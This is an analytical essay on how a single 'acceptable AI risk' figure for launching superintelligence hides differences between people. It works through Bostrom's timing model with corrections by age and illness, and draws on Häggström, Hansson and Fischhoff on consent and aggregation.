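# How a single "acceptable AI risk" for humanity hides differences between people

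## What "acceptable risk" means and why people's limits differ

Acceptable risk is the highest chance of a bad outcome at which going ahead is still preferable to a stated alternative, in a person's judgment or under a given rule. In debates about artificial intelligence, the term mostly concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. Such a system might cure diseases and lengthen lives, but it might also kill everyone. Writers on this subject often ask how much danger humanity should accept for the cures, and they often answer with a single percentage.

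Suppose a company proposes to launch a superintelligence, and everyone agrees that the launch has a 10 percent chance of killing everybody (a probability often called P(doom)). People can still disagree about when to launch. A healthy student of 22 wants the company to wait, since she would lose little by waiting a few years for safety work that might greatly reduce the risk. A man with perhaps a year to live wants the launch tomorrow, because he will be dead before a safer version arrives. A woman who cares most about future generations wants no launch until the probability is close to zero, even if that takes a century and she never sees the result.

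So they disagree about how much risk of catastrophe to accept, not about how likely it is. The mathematician Olle Häggström separates these two questions in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), where he uses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's term "Faust parameter" for the probability of extinction that a person would tolerate. We can't infer either number from someone's opposition to a launch. One opponent may put the probability of catastrophe at 1 percent and accept no more than 0.1 percent, while another puts it at 40 percent and would have accepted 20 percent. Outside thought experiments, the two numbers are hard to separate, partly because, as Häggström points out, nobody has reliable estimates of the probability of catastrophe for new AI models.

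Whether someone would accept a danger is a separate question from whether they may impose it on other people. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening bridge with a family in the back seat. The jump would save five minutes, at a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström thinks the family should refuse, but the driver at least asks. By his account, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives a rogue AI would endanger. Two decades earlier, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) that people take, run or impose risks, and that it matters morally whether a man who gambles for a fortune stakes his own life or somebody else's. The dying man's willingness to take a risk himself therefore gives him no authority to impose it on the student.

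Consent on this scale is hard to define. Hansson observes that if everyone holds a veto, you can forbid your neighbour to drive, he can forbid you to heat your house with coal, and everyone blocks everyone else. Some philosophers appeal instead to hypothetical consent, meaning what people would agree to under fair conditions, but Hansson doubts that those people would all share one rule for choosing under risk. Häggström also gives up the individual veto and asks for democratically legitimate collective consent. In the 2026 essay *Full speed ahead!*, he sets the minimum at a solid majority of the world's population.

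### Where the differences come from

The student and the dying man accept different levels of risk mostly because their stakes differ, meaning what each stands to lose if the launch fails and to gain if it succeeds. Those stakes depend partly on the mortality hazard, which here is the chance of dying within a year from ordinary causes. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) puts this hazard at 0.05 to 0.08 percent for healthy people aged 20 to 25 in developed countries. At that rate, the student's chance of dying during a five-year wait would be at most about 0.4 percent. The man would almost certainly die before the wait ended.

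The quality of the years matters as well as their number. Health economists measure both with quality-adjusted life years, which usually count a year of full health as one and a year of illness as less than one. A person whose present years are bad has less to lose and, if the launch goes well, more to gain. Bostrom concludes that, other things equal, the old, the sick and the poor should prefer an earlier launch than comfortable, secure people should.

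That is a claim about their interests, and he concedes that it may not match what they would say. An old woman with a beloved grandchild, for example, may want more caution than her own prospects would justify. Häggström goes further in his objection, because he thinks most people care about much more than their own well-being. He thinks the average person, offered a thousand years of life in exchange for a sizeable chance of an AI apocalypse, would find the question bizarre. He offers this as a guess, without survey evidence, but it is a fair reason not to infer anyone's limit from their age and health alone.

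Two people with identical stakes can still disagree about how much risk is acceptable because they differ in risk attitude, which is how strongly a person prefers a safe outcome to a gamble with the same average result. Bostrom's example is a coin flip in which heads doubles your remaining lifespan and tails kills you at once. On average, the flip leaves you with as many years as before. He thinks few people would take it, and that some would still refuse if heads also came with $10,000 or an extra year of life.

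Time discounting means giving a benefit less weight the later it comes, and it is separate from the fear of not living to see the benefit. Somebody who discounts at 3 percent a year gives a year of life fifty years from now less than a quarter of the weight of a year now, even if she is sure to be alive for it. If the main benefit of a launch is centuries of extra life, she gives most of that benefit much less weight, but she still gives full weight to the risk of dying this year.

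The woman who wants to hold out for a probability near zero differs from the other two in her moral view. On a person-affecting view, a choice matters only for how it affects people who exist now or who will exist whatever anyone chooses, and people never being born is no loss. An impersonal view also counts the value of lives that may or may not come to exist, so extinction is a far greater loss than the eight billion lives it ends. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter greatly, often decisively, in present choices. AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy organisation critical of the idea, gives the example of the chance of human extinction outweighing a present improvement such as a new hospital.

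A forum post, *Possible Divergence in AGI Risk Tolerance between Selfish and Altruistic agents*, illustrates the contrast with a choice between getting AGI today with a 50 percent chance of extinction and waiting 70 years to get it with a 1 percent chance. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) If the world waits, a 55-year-old will live another 15 to 50 years and then die. The gamble gives him even odds of living for millennia, so it might make sense from his own point of view. The post's author finds the same gamble abhorrent because it puts all future lives at risk. The author calls the two outlooks selfish and altruistic, but a commenter replied that the real divide is between longtermists and everyone else. The commenter's distinction is better, because someone could give her life for strangers and still hold a person-affecting view.

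### No figure without an alternative

*Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980), a report to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, examined how societies decide which dangers to put up with. It argued that every such decision is a choice between alternatives, so no all-purpose number can express "acceptable risk" for a society. People accept an option along with its risk, benefits and price, and a danger that seems fine in one option can be outrageous in another.

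The student turned the launch down because she could wait. If the only alternative were no superintelligence ever, she might well accept a 10 percent risk, since refusing would mean aging and dying as people do now. Her limit changes even though her stakes in the launch, her tolerance for risk and her morals are the same in both cases. When the alternative is delay, the relevant limit is the launch-now threshold, the catastrophe probability below which launching at once is better than waiting for more safety work. Someone who can wait can also choose to wait forever, so this threshold can never be higher than the same person's limit when the alternative is never launching.

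Company managers may have a different comparison in mind. If they expect a rival to launch next month at 15 percent risk, they can call their own 10 percent acceptable while wishing that nobody launched at all. Their worry is plausible, and Bostrom lists the shift of work to less scrupulous developers among the ways a pause could backfire. A critic who compares the same launch with a worldwide halt can reject it without disagreeing with the managers about the size of the danger. Which comparison is appropriate then depends largely on whether the rival is real and whether a halt is possible. Fischhoff and colleagues found in older disputes that the controlling factor was often how someone had defined the problem, including which options they considered. They concluded that even choosing a method for setting acceptable risk is a political decision.

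A person who accepts a 2 percent risk of extinction also has to say whether that covers one AI release or all of them. Häggström warns against applying a limit to each release separately. If 2 percent is acceptable for one model, it is presumably acceptable for its successor and for every competitor's model, and after a few dozen releases humanity is more likely extinct than alive. (If each release carries an independent 2 percent risk, the chance of extinction passes 50 percent at the 35th.)

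In *Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff (1994) argued that a risk should be judged together with the benefits of the technology that brings it and the views of everyone who may be exposed. He disagreed with the idea that a small enough danger needs no comparison, which is roughly the thinking behind some of the fixed limits that safety regulators use.

### What "humanity accepts 10 percent" could mean

This hypothetical example adds two neighbours to the three people from the beginning. All five compare the launch with the same ten-year wait. The woman who thinks of future generations would accept a 1 percent risk, one neighbour 2 percent, the student 5 percent, the other neighbour 12 percent and the dying man 80 percent.

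There are several honest ways to combine these five limits into one, and they give different results. The average is 20 percent, so by that measure the group accepts the launch with a 10 percent risk, although three of its five members would refuse it. The average is that high mostly because of the dying man's limit of 80 percent. A majority vote gives a limit of 5 percent, the highest risk that three of the five would accept. If the most cautious person decides, the limit is 1 percent.

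"The average person's limit" is also ambiguous. It can mean the average of everyone's limits, as it does here, or the limit of one imaginary person of average age with average prospects. These limits can differ, and the imaginary person may not resemble anyone in the group.

Deferring to the most cautious person respects every refusal, but among eight billion people somebody will always refuse, so the rule becomes a ban. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, the philosopher Lara Buchak (2019) proposes a less extreme rule for climate policy, where a government also has to choose for people whose attitudes to risk it does not know. Her rule puts more weight on a policy's worse possible consequences but still some on the better ones, so it favours cautious people without giving them a veto.

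Or the percentage may be the limit set by a planner, an imaginary official who polls nobody but adds up the gains and losses of everyone affected and picks the option with the best total. Her limit depends on what she counts and how she weighs it. If she is a prioritarian, she gives a benefit more weight when it goes to someone who is worse off. The dying man's interests then count for more, and her limit probably rises; Bostrom argues that priority for the worse off generally favours an earlier launch. If she also counts people who may never be born, her limit drops, possibly below that of anyone in the room.

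### One chooser with one life

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. A patient who agrees to surgery takes the risk and gains the extra years herself, so she can fairly weigh one against the other. Treating humanity like that patient is a mistake. The philosopher John Rawls made this objection to utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being. The course notes *Rawls and utilitarianism* explain that utilitarians apply the way a person makes decisions about her own life to a whole society, where the people who make the sacrifices often do not get the rewards.

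Hansson gives the example of a polluting factory in Sweden whose economic gains to the country exceed its harm to health, though the neighbours bear all of the harm and receive a small share of the gains. Fischhoff adds in *Risk*, a guide to such controversies, that cost-benefit analysts seldom remind their readers that totals leave out who is harmed and who benefits. Hansson also describes a gas leak that a single repairman can stop at a 90 percent risk of his own death. The alternative is to vent the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying, or ten expected deaths. Sending the repairman in results in fewer expected deaths, but Hansson holds that a rational person may still decline to send him.

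Unlike with a factory, everyone faces the same probability of dying in a catastrophe caused by a launch, but they would lose different amounts of life. The student would lose some sixty years and the dying man one. Waiting isn't neutral either, because it makes the student safer by using up time the dying man does not have. Either decision harms some people for a benefit that mostly goes to others, and those gains do not compensate the people who die.

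If eight billion people each face a 10 percent chance of dying, that could mean a one in ten chance that everyone dies, or the certain death of 800 million people chosen by lot. This distinction doesn't arise for a single patient. Bostrom remarks in a footnote that P(doom) can stand for the expected share of the population that dies, and the two cases come out equal in a sum of living people's expected years. Most people would probably not treat them as equal. Some would think the lottery worse because people are certain to be killed, while others would think the gamble worse because it could leave nobody to have children or remember the dead.

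## A 97 percent threshold for the average living person

Bostrom takes a person-affecting view and does the planner's calculation for everyone now alive. His first result is that if superintelligence would let people live for about 1,400 years, launching it raises the average person's life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent.

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a heart bypass operation. Some critics, among them the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and his co-author Tam Hunt, have compared it to Russian roulette, a game that anyone can safely refuse to play. Bostrom objects that refusing superintelligence keeps nobody safe, because without it about 170,000 people die every day and the rest of us will die within decades. The patient in his comparison has severe heart disease. Without the operation she has perhaps a few months to live, and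 her small daily risk of a fatal heart attack keeps adding up. The operation is far more dangerous than any one of those days, but if she survives it she gains years of better health.

The patient also has to decide when to have the operation. A more skilful surgeon may become available, but she could die waiting for him. Most of the paper is about timing. The comparison correctly shows that the alternative isn't safe, but it makes the decision look more urgent than it is for most people. The heart patient has months to live, while the average person in Bostrom's calculation has 40 years, which is usually long enough to find out whether a better surgeon will become available.

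### Launch now or never

The simplest version of the model has two options. If nobody ever launches superintelligence, the average person lives another 40 years. Bostrom gets this number by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73, and rounding. If someone launches it today, everyone dies at once with probability x. Otherwise, new medicine holds everybody's mortality hazard at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. People who face that same small risk every year, and never age, live for 1/0.0007 years on average, or roughly 1,400. Launching gives the higher life expectancy if

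(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

which holds when x is below 97.1 percent. At a risk of exactly 97 percent, the average comes to 42 years, slightly more than the 40 people have anyway. Nobody would actually live those 42 years, of course. Most likely everyone would be dead that day, and the average is as high as it is because of the 3 percent chance of 1,400 years.

The general formula allows for other lifespans, and for years that are better or worse to live. Launching now beats never launching if

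x < 1 − (q₀ · m₁) / (q₁ · m₀)

Here m₀ is the mortality hazard before a launch and m₁ the hazard after a successful one. The weights q₀ and q₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after. At a constant hazard m, people live another 1/m years on average, so 40 years corresponds to an m₀ of 0.025, or 2.5 percent a year, and 1,400 years to an m₁ of about 0.0007. The fraction in the formula is the value of the life people already have divided by the value of the life they would get if the launch succeeded. The threshold rises from 97.1 to 98.6 percent if years after the launch are twice as good as years now, and to 99.7 percent if they are ten times as good.

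The length of the new lives matters much more. Bostrom also considers a success that adds only 20 years, perhaps because aging turns out to be hard to treat. People then risk 40 years to get 60, and the threshold falls to 33 percent (67 percent if the years are also twice as good). If a success merely doubled the 40 years, the threshold would be 50 percent. Longer lives would hardly change the 97 percent threshold, since even a million years would raise it only to just under 100.

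In a reply to a reader, Bostrom conceded that he had picked the 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, to illustrate that life expectancy can go up even at high levels of risk. According to IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans*, he told a podcast in November 2026 that the estimate was perhaps "a quite conservative lower bound". The article adds that neither the paper nor the interview offers clinical evidence that such lifespans are possible. This lack of evidence seems a more important worry than the chance that the estimate is too low, because the threshold would change much more if lifespans fell far short of 1,400 years than if they far exceeded it.

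The formula also excludes launches that people survive but find worse than death, because Bostrom requires both quality weights to be positive. One reader of his online version thought a near miss could lead to such an outcome, for example if an AI obeyed a few powerful people who kept everyone else in permanent servitude.

### When waiting makes the launch safer

For many people who oppose a launch now, like the student of 22, the real alternative is a safer launch later. In the timing model, people keep dying at the rate m₀ while they wait, but safety research makes the eventual launch less dangerous. If the catastrophe probability today is p₀ and falls by a fixed fraction g each year, then after t years it is

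p₀ · e^(−rt), with r = −ln(1 − g)

The r is the yearly rate of progress, rewritten for a risk that falls continuously instead of once a year. For progress of 10 percent a year it is about 0.105. The expected number of remaining years, if the launch happens at time t, is then

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) · (1 − p₀ · e^(−rt)) / m₁

The first term counts the years people live during the wait. The second multiplies the chance of still being alive at the launch by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. Waiting raises one of those chances and lowers the other. The best delay comes at the point where a little more waiting would cost as much as it gains:

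t* = (1/r) · ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Suppose the risk today is 50 percent and safety research reduces it by 10 percent a year. With m₀ + r at 0.1304 and m₀ − m₁ at 0.0243, the expression in brackets is 0.5 × 0.1304 / 0.0243, or about 2.68. Its natural logarithm is 0.987, and dividing that by 0.1054 gives 9.4 years, the figure in Bostrom's table.

During those 9.4 years the risk falls from 50 to about 19 percent, while about 21 percent of the people now alive die of ordinary causes. The average person's chance of reaching the long life rises from 50 to 64 percent, and life expectancy from 700 years to about 910. So the delay is well worth it for the average person, but those who die before the launch get nothing from the extra safety.

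If the formula gives a delay of zero or less, the best time to launch is now. This happens when the risk is no higher than the launch-now threshold:

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

With no safety progress, r is zero and the threshold is 97.1 percent, the same as in the choice between now and never. If researchers remove 1 percent of the remaining risk each year, the threshold is 69 percent. It is 19 percent if they remove 10 percent a year, about 3 percent if they remove 50 percent, and 1 percent if they could remove 90 percent. For people with the same lifespans and values, the highest acceptable risk therefore ranges from 1 to 97 percent, depending only on how quickly a delay would make the launch safer.

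Long delays are best at intermediate rates of safety progress, mostly when the initial risk is very high. Starting from a 50 percent risk, the best delay is zero when safety improves by 1 percent a year, 9.4 years at 10 percent, 3.9 years at 50 percent and 1.7 years at 90 percent. Bostrom explains that slow progress gives people little reason to wait, while fast progress completes most of the safety work early.

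Bostrom's table gives the wrong delay for an initial risk of 95 percent and safety progress of 1 percent a year. It lists 14.3 years, but the correct figure is about 31.4. A reader found the error by programming the model, and the formula confirms the correction. The 14.3 figure is correct for an initial risk of 80 percent, in the next column, so the error looks like a copying mistake.

The wait does end in this model, even though the living always have about 40 years left. A planner who repeats the calculation every year gets a shorter remaining delay each time, because the risk has fallen. A year into the worked example, the risk is 45 percent and the best remaining delay is 8.4 years.

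### Discounting, better years and caution

So far, a year of life in the year 3000 has counted as much as next year. With time discounting of 3 percent a year, the 1,400 years are worth about 33 undiscounted years, and the 40 years about 18. People would be risking 18 years to gain 33, so the highest risk at which launching now beats never launching drops from 97 to 44 percent. In Bostrom's tables, this discount rate changes the entry for a 50 percent risk with no safety progress from "launch asap" to "never".

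If years after the launch are twice as good as present ones, the highest risk at which launching beats never launching goes back up to 72 percent, and delays become shorter. But with a 3 percent discount rate and safety progress of 10 percent a year, the launch-now threshold cannot go above 34 percent, however good life after the launch would be. This is because a better future makes people want it sooner but also gives them more reason to protect their chance of reaching it.

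Whether an impatient person wants an earlier or a later launch depends on this quality difference. In the worked example, the risk is 50 percent and yearly progress is 10 percent. If years after the launch are no better than now, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent lengthens the best delay from 10.4 to 12.5 years, because the distant centuries count for less. If those years are twice as good, the same change shortens the best delay from 7.7 to 5.7 years, because the impatient person also wants the improvement in her daily life sooner.

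Bostrom then assumes that ten more years matter less to someone who already expects 1,390 than to someone who expects 30. He gives x years of life, already discounted and adjusted for quality, a value of x^(1−γ)/(1−γ). The larger γ is, the faster the value of additional years falls, and the more cautious the person is about risking the years she has. His main figure for γ is 0.26, taken from studies in health economics.

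A γ of 0.26 reflects fairly mild caution. A person with this γ would turn down the double-or-nothing coin flip, but she would take it if heads multiplied her remaining years by about 2.6. Anyone who would refuse that offer too is more cautious than the model's main case, and someone who would refuse even a tenfold gain is far outside the range Bostrom tests.

The table shows the effect of each change when safety improves by 10 percent a year. The delays are Bostrom's, and the last column follows from his formulas with safety progress set to zero.

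| Assumptions | Best delay at 20% initial risk | At 50% | At 80% | Highest risk at which now beats never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 97% |
| 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 44% |
| 3% discounting, later years twice as good | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | 72% |
| The same, with diminishing value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 61% |

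The delays differ by a few years from row to row, and Bostrom concludes that his basic result survives these changes. That is fair for the delays, but much less so for the last column, where an ordinary discount rate cuts the 97 percent threshold by more than half. The delays also don't make launching safe. In the bottom row, where the risk starts at 50 percent, launching after the recommended 8.4 years still carries a 21 percent chance of killing everyone.

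### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

All of this assumes that someone could launch today and that safety improves steadily. Bostrom therefore builds a version with two stages: the years before anyone has a system capable of AGI, and a pause between having one and launching it. He expects safety work to go fastest at the start of the pause, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. In his scenarios the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about the first three and a half months, then at 25 percent for a year, and more slowly after that. The best pause is then often between a few months and a few years. If AGI is five years away and the initial risk is 20 percent, a planner who controlled both stages would skip the five years, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years, which cuts the risk roughly in half. Bostrom's advice is thus to be "swift to harbor,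 slow to berth". The early burst of safety progress is plausible but assumed, and the advice to hurry through the first stage depends heavily on it.

A planner who can test the system should not set the length of the pause in advance. Bostrom models a series of imperfect tests that a dangerous system tends to fail, and lets the planner launch or keep working depending on the results. Testing can make the planner wait longer or launch sooner. In one scenario, the average pause rises from 1.5 to 3 years and the average risk at launch falls from 15 to under 12 percent. In another, the pause falls from 6.3 to 4.2 years and the risk at launch rises slightly.

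The pause should also be longer if ordinary medicine makes waiting less deadly. If AGI is available now and the initial risk is 80 percent, an anti-aging treatment that needs no superintelligence and lowers mortality to the level of healthy 20-year-olds would lengthen the best pause from 6.3 to 18 years. One reader complained that Bostrom admits such a treatment could delay the best launch date considerably but never estimates how likely it is. This is a good complaint, since launching AGI is urgent only if nothing else can prevent deaths from aging. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine would favour a later launch, but that it has been slow so far.

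### What Bostrom does not claim

Exame's *‘Todos morrem mesmo’* (2026), an article in a Brazilian business magazine, described a launch that destroys humanity in 96 of 100 cases as mathematically justifiable by the paper's logic. Bostrom rejects this kind of reading. He told a reader that saying the model shows a 97 percent risk to be "acceptable" would risk being highly misleading. The model shows only that, under its assumptions, a launch raises life expectancy as long as the risk is below that level, and it leaves out diminishing value and the differences between people. He has a point, but the misreading is partly his own fault, because the table that gives the 97.1 percent figure is titled "Acceptable AI-risk if post-AGI life expectancy is 1,400 years".

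The paper also doesn't endorse a policy. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not on its own imply particular recommendations, because nobody controls the date of a launch and trying to change it could have other effects, such as military secrecy or a pause that never ends. In his introduction to the online version, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. The PDF calls it "clear" that our individual life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, while the online version calls it only "plausible".

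Bostrom does not fully endorse the moral view behind the calculation either. When several readers objected that it leaves out future people, he answered that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more complex position, and that working out each part's implications separately is useful.

In a comment on Bostrom's post, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit raised a different objection, which applies even if only living people count. He argued that the surgery comparison leaves out what the patient wants. People want their children to be happy, and some want to live in a world they can understand, but the calculation includes only years of life and their quality. In Kulveit's view, a utilitarian planner ends up deciding when to operate. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision and that analyzing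 the tradeoffs can help her. This answer works for one patient, but less well for eight billion people who share one operation. Kulveit also predicted that people would cite the paper as vague support for going faster, and Bostrom agreed that this was plausible.

### One hazard for eight billion people

The timing model gives everyone the same 2.5 percent chance of dying each year. Among eight billion people, that would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year. The 170,000 daily deaths Bostrom mentions add up to about 62 million a year, or 0.8 percent of the population. Both rates can fit an average of 40 remaining years, because most people are fairly young and will die decades from now. The model's constant risk puts many of those deaths in the next few years instead.

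This makes no difference to the choice between now and never, which depends only on the average lifespan. But the harm from a short delay depends on how many people die during it, and the model's figure for that is about three times too high at the start. If safety improves by 10 percent a year, replacing the model's annual death rate of 2.5 percent with the actual 0.8 percent lowers the launch-now threshold from 19 percent to about 6, without any change in moral view or in the estimated danger from AI. The threshold would rise again as the people now alive grew older.

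An earlier model, Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), weighs the danger of a launch against the other risks to civilisation that accumulate during a delay, rather than against individual deaths from disease and old age. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and thought that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept a higher risk.

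An average can also hide who benefits. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch gives everyone the low hazard. If instead only a tenth of the population receives the new treatments and everyone else lives out the usual 40 years, average life expectancy after a success is 176 years. Launching now then still gives a higher average life expectancy than never launching at any risk below 77 percent, but nine people out of ten would face that risk of immediate death and gain nothing from a success.

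In his main calculation, Bostrom gives everyone, from a schoolgirl to her great-grandfather, the same 2.5 percent chance of dying this year and the same average of 40 years left to live. A person who never ages and always has that risk would not exist even if everyone got the treatments. Healthy people in their early twenties face about one thirty-fifth of that risk, and a man with a year to live faces many times as much.

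## The same model at ages 20, 50 and 80

Bostrom accepts that the best launch date differs between young and old, but he gives no figures by age. The figures below come from putting particular ages and illnesses into his timing formula, and then into a corrected version of it.

In this example, a man is 80, his daughter is 50 and her son is 20. They have about 9, 30 and 60 years left, which is close to the American average for their ages. They share the same values, agree on how great the danger is, and would each live another 1,400 years on average after a successful launch. Safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year.

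In the formula, the son has 60 years left and so faces a constant mortality hazard of 1/60, or 1.7 percent a year. His launch-now threshold is then (0.0167 − 0.0007) / (0.0167 + 0.1054), or 13 percent. His mother's is 24 percent and his grandfather's is 51 percent. If the risk today is 50 percent, the son does best with a launch in 12.7 years and his mother with one in 7.2 years. The grandfather does best with a launch today, because the risk is just below his threshold.

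Their average threshold is 29 percent. Suppose the risk is 29 percent, and somebody launches because the family accepts that much on average. Two of the three would have done better by waiting, the mother for 2 years and the son for 7.6. The son gets 994 expected years from launching now and would have gotten 1,080 by waiting 7.6 years. But if the family waits that long, his grandfather's expected years fall from 994 to about 530.

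The three family members have 33 years left on average, and someone with 33 years left has yet another threshold, 22 percent. A majority vote would set the limit at 24 percent. All three numbers could be described as "what the family accepts", but the son would reject a launch at any of them.

### With real death rates

The formula treats the grandfather's average of 9 remaining years as a one in nine chance of dying this year, which overstates his present danger. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) gives an American's chance of dying at 80 as 4.6 percent, rising to 7.8 percent at 85 and 13.8 percent at 90. The formula overstates the danger to his grandson much more, since the grandson's real chance of dying this year is 0.07 percent, about a twenty-third of the formula's figure.

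A simpler rule gets around this. Suppose each of them cares only about being alive for a successful launch, because the years before it hardly matter next to 1,400. If p is the current risk and r the rate of safety progress, a year of waiting raises the chance of success by a proportion of about r·p/(1 − p). The same year lowers the chance of being alive by the hazard. A person should therefore wait as long as

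r · p/(1 − p) > current hazard

At a 50 percent risk, the left side is 10.5 percent a year. The formula put the grandfather's hazard at 11.1 percent, which implied that he should launch at once. His real hazard is below 5 percent, so he should wait. Over time, the left side shrinks as the launch gets safer, and his hazard grows as he ages. The two become equal after about three years.

| | Son, 20 | Mother, 50 | Grandfather, 80 |
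|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly hazard in the formula | 1.7% | 3.3% | 11.1% |
| Actual chance of dying this year | 0.07% | 0.39% | 4.6% |
| Launch-now threshold, formula | 13% | 24% | 51% |
| Launch-now threshold, actual death rates | 0.6% | 3% | 30% |
| Best delay at 50% risk, formula | 12.7 years | 7.2 years | none |
| Best delay at 50% risk, actual death rates | 27 years | 15 years | 3 years |

So the real gap between the youngest and the oldest is about 24 years, twice what the formula gives. Counting the years they live while waiting would add a little over a year to the son's delay and at most a few months to the others'. The delays also differ somewhat by sex. With the death rates in the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, the delays at ages 20, 50 and 80 are about 25, 14 and 2 years for men and 29, 16 and 3 years for women.

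The son's threshold is so low because, at 20, his risk of death already equals the one Bostrom assumes for everyone after a successful launch. A launch this year would not improve his chance of surviving the year. He would gain protection from growing old, but he can do without that protection for decades.

Biologists have a similar rule for when an animal should start to reproduce. According to *Why wait?* (2026), organisms should delay maturity while their fertility grows with age at a faster rate than the mortality rate and population growth rate combined. If young and adult animals die at different rates, only the death rate of the young counts against waiting. Likewise, the son's decision depends on how dangerous the wait is and hardly at all on how long he would live without a launch.

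The correction changes the advice most when safety work is slow. Bostrom remarks that slow progress gives people little reason to wait, and his main table lists "launch asap" for a 50 percent risk and progress of 1 percent a year. Both are right for the grandfather, but his daughter would do better to wait about 10 years and her son about 35. Waiting that long would raise the son's chance of reaching the long life from 50 to 60 percent.

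A wait of 27 years depends on safety work staying productive for that long. If progress stopped after ten years, the mother and son would both want the launch then, and most of their disagreement with the grandfather would disappear. The gap also narrows if people are impatient and life is much better after the launch. With 3 percent discounting and post-launch years twice as good as present ones, the best delays are about 14 years for the son, 11 for the mother and 3 for the grandfather. Medical progress would widen the gap again, because the life table applies 2024 death rates to every future year, and the son will probably face lower ones.

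People of the same age can differ almost as much. Arias and colleagues estimate that a 20-year-old American Indian or Alaska Native will live 52.5 more years on average, and a 20-year-old Asian American 66.3. At a 50 percent risk, their best delays are roughly 20 and 32 years. An official who used the national figure for 20-year-olds would launch too late for the first person and too early for the second.

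### A 30-year-old with five years to live

Illness can matter more than age. Suppose a woman of 30 has a disease that leaves her five years to live on average, with the same danger of death every year. (These numbers are invented, and real diseases vary widely.) Her hazard is 20 percent a year, about what an average American faces at 93, and her launch-now threshold is 65 percent. If the AI risk is 50 percent, she wants the launch today, while a healthy woman of the same age does best to wait 23 years.

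Another patient may be in just as much danger this year and still have reason to wait. Say she faces the 20 percent hazard only during two years of treatment, and ordinary death rates if she survives. A launch today gives her a 50 percent chance of the long life. Waiting 23 years gives her a 61 percent chance, even though she has a one in three chance of dying during the treatment. The rule of comparing this year's hazard with this year's gain in safety works only when the hazard stays level or rises, so she has to consider her whole prognosis.

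The claim that "the sick" want speed holds for people who are unlikely to recover. It may not hold for someone with a dangerous but curable illness, who has most of a normal life to lose.

### One date for the whole family

All three family members must share one launch. The table shows each member's chance of being alive for a launch and surviving it, assuming the American death rates, a 50 percent risk today and progress of 10 percent a year.

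| Launch | Risk at launch | Son, 20 | Mother, 50 | Grandfather, 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| In 3 years | 36% | 63% | 63% | 54% |
| In 8 years | 22% | 78% | 75% | 44% |
| In 15 years | 10% | 88% | 80% | 15% |
| In 27 years | 3% | 93% | 68% | almost 0% |

A planner who wants as many of the family as possible to reach the long life would launch in about 8 years, at a 22 percent risk. The son and his mother would both want to keep waiting then, and the grandfather would have launched five years earlier at a higher risk. The planner's date lowers the son's chance of reaching the long life by 15 percentage points compared with the date he would choose, and it leaves the grandfather worse off than a launch today would. The planner can reasonably defend the date as a compromise, but 22 percent isn't a level of risk that the family "accepts".

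The grandfather's chances differ by only four points between a launch today and one in three years, but a 15-year delay takes away most of his chance. Someone campaigning on his behalf should therefore worry much more about open-ended pauses than about short ones.

### Who is worse off?

The planner could also give priority to the worse off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, partly because the worse off have less to lose and more to gain, and partly because the sick and the old are less able to wait for better odds. If the planner in the example counts the grandfather's survival double, the best launch date moves from about 8 years away to about 6.

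This priority is separate from the idea that an extra year does more good to someone with few years left. Bostrom compares it to choosing whether to give $100 to a poor person or a rich one. The poor person would probably benefit more. But even if the rich person has no cash on him, needs a taxi and would benefit just as much, a prioritarian would still give the money to the poor person because she is worse off overall.

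Bostrom thinks the argument also holds for poor countries, even though people there are younger and might therefore prefer to wait. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap is smaller when one compares the years that living people have left, but the poor can still expect to die sooner on average.

The harder question is whether the grandfather really is worse off than his grandson. Bostrom sets out four ways to decide, and they disagree.

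Giving priority to the worse off favours an earlier launch if we measure by years left, because the grandfather has fewer, and a later launch if we measure by years already lived, because the grandson has had fewer. Bostrom thinks the second measure is mistaken. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic condition that will kill them both at 30, and a single dose of a therapy that would let one of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim just because he has lived less. Their claims seem equal, or perhaps the 20-year-old's is stronger.

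A third measure is total lifespan, past and future years together, which gives the two patients equal claims. Bostrom argues that in rich countries this also favours an earlier launch. Young people can expect decades of medical progress, so he thinks the shortest total lifespans may belong to people who are now around 80. (For poor countries he leaves the answer open, because many children there die in infancy.)

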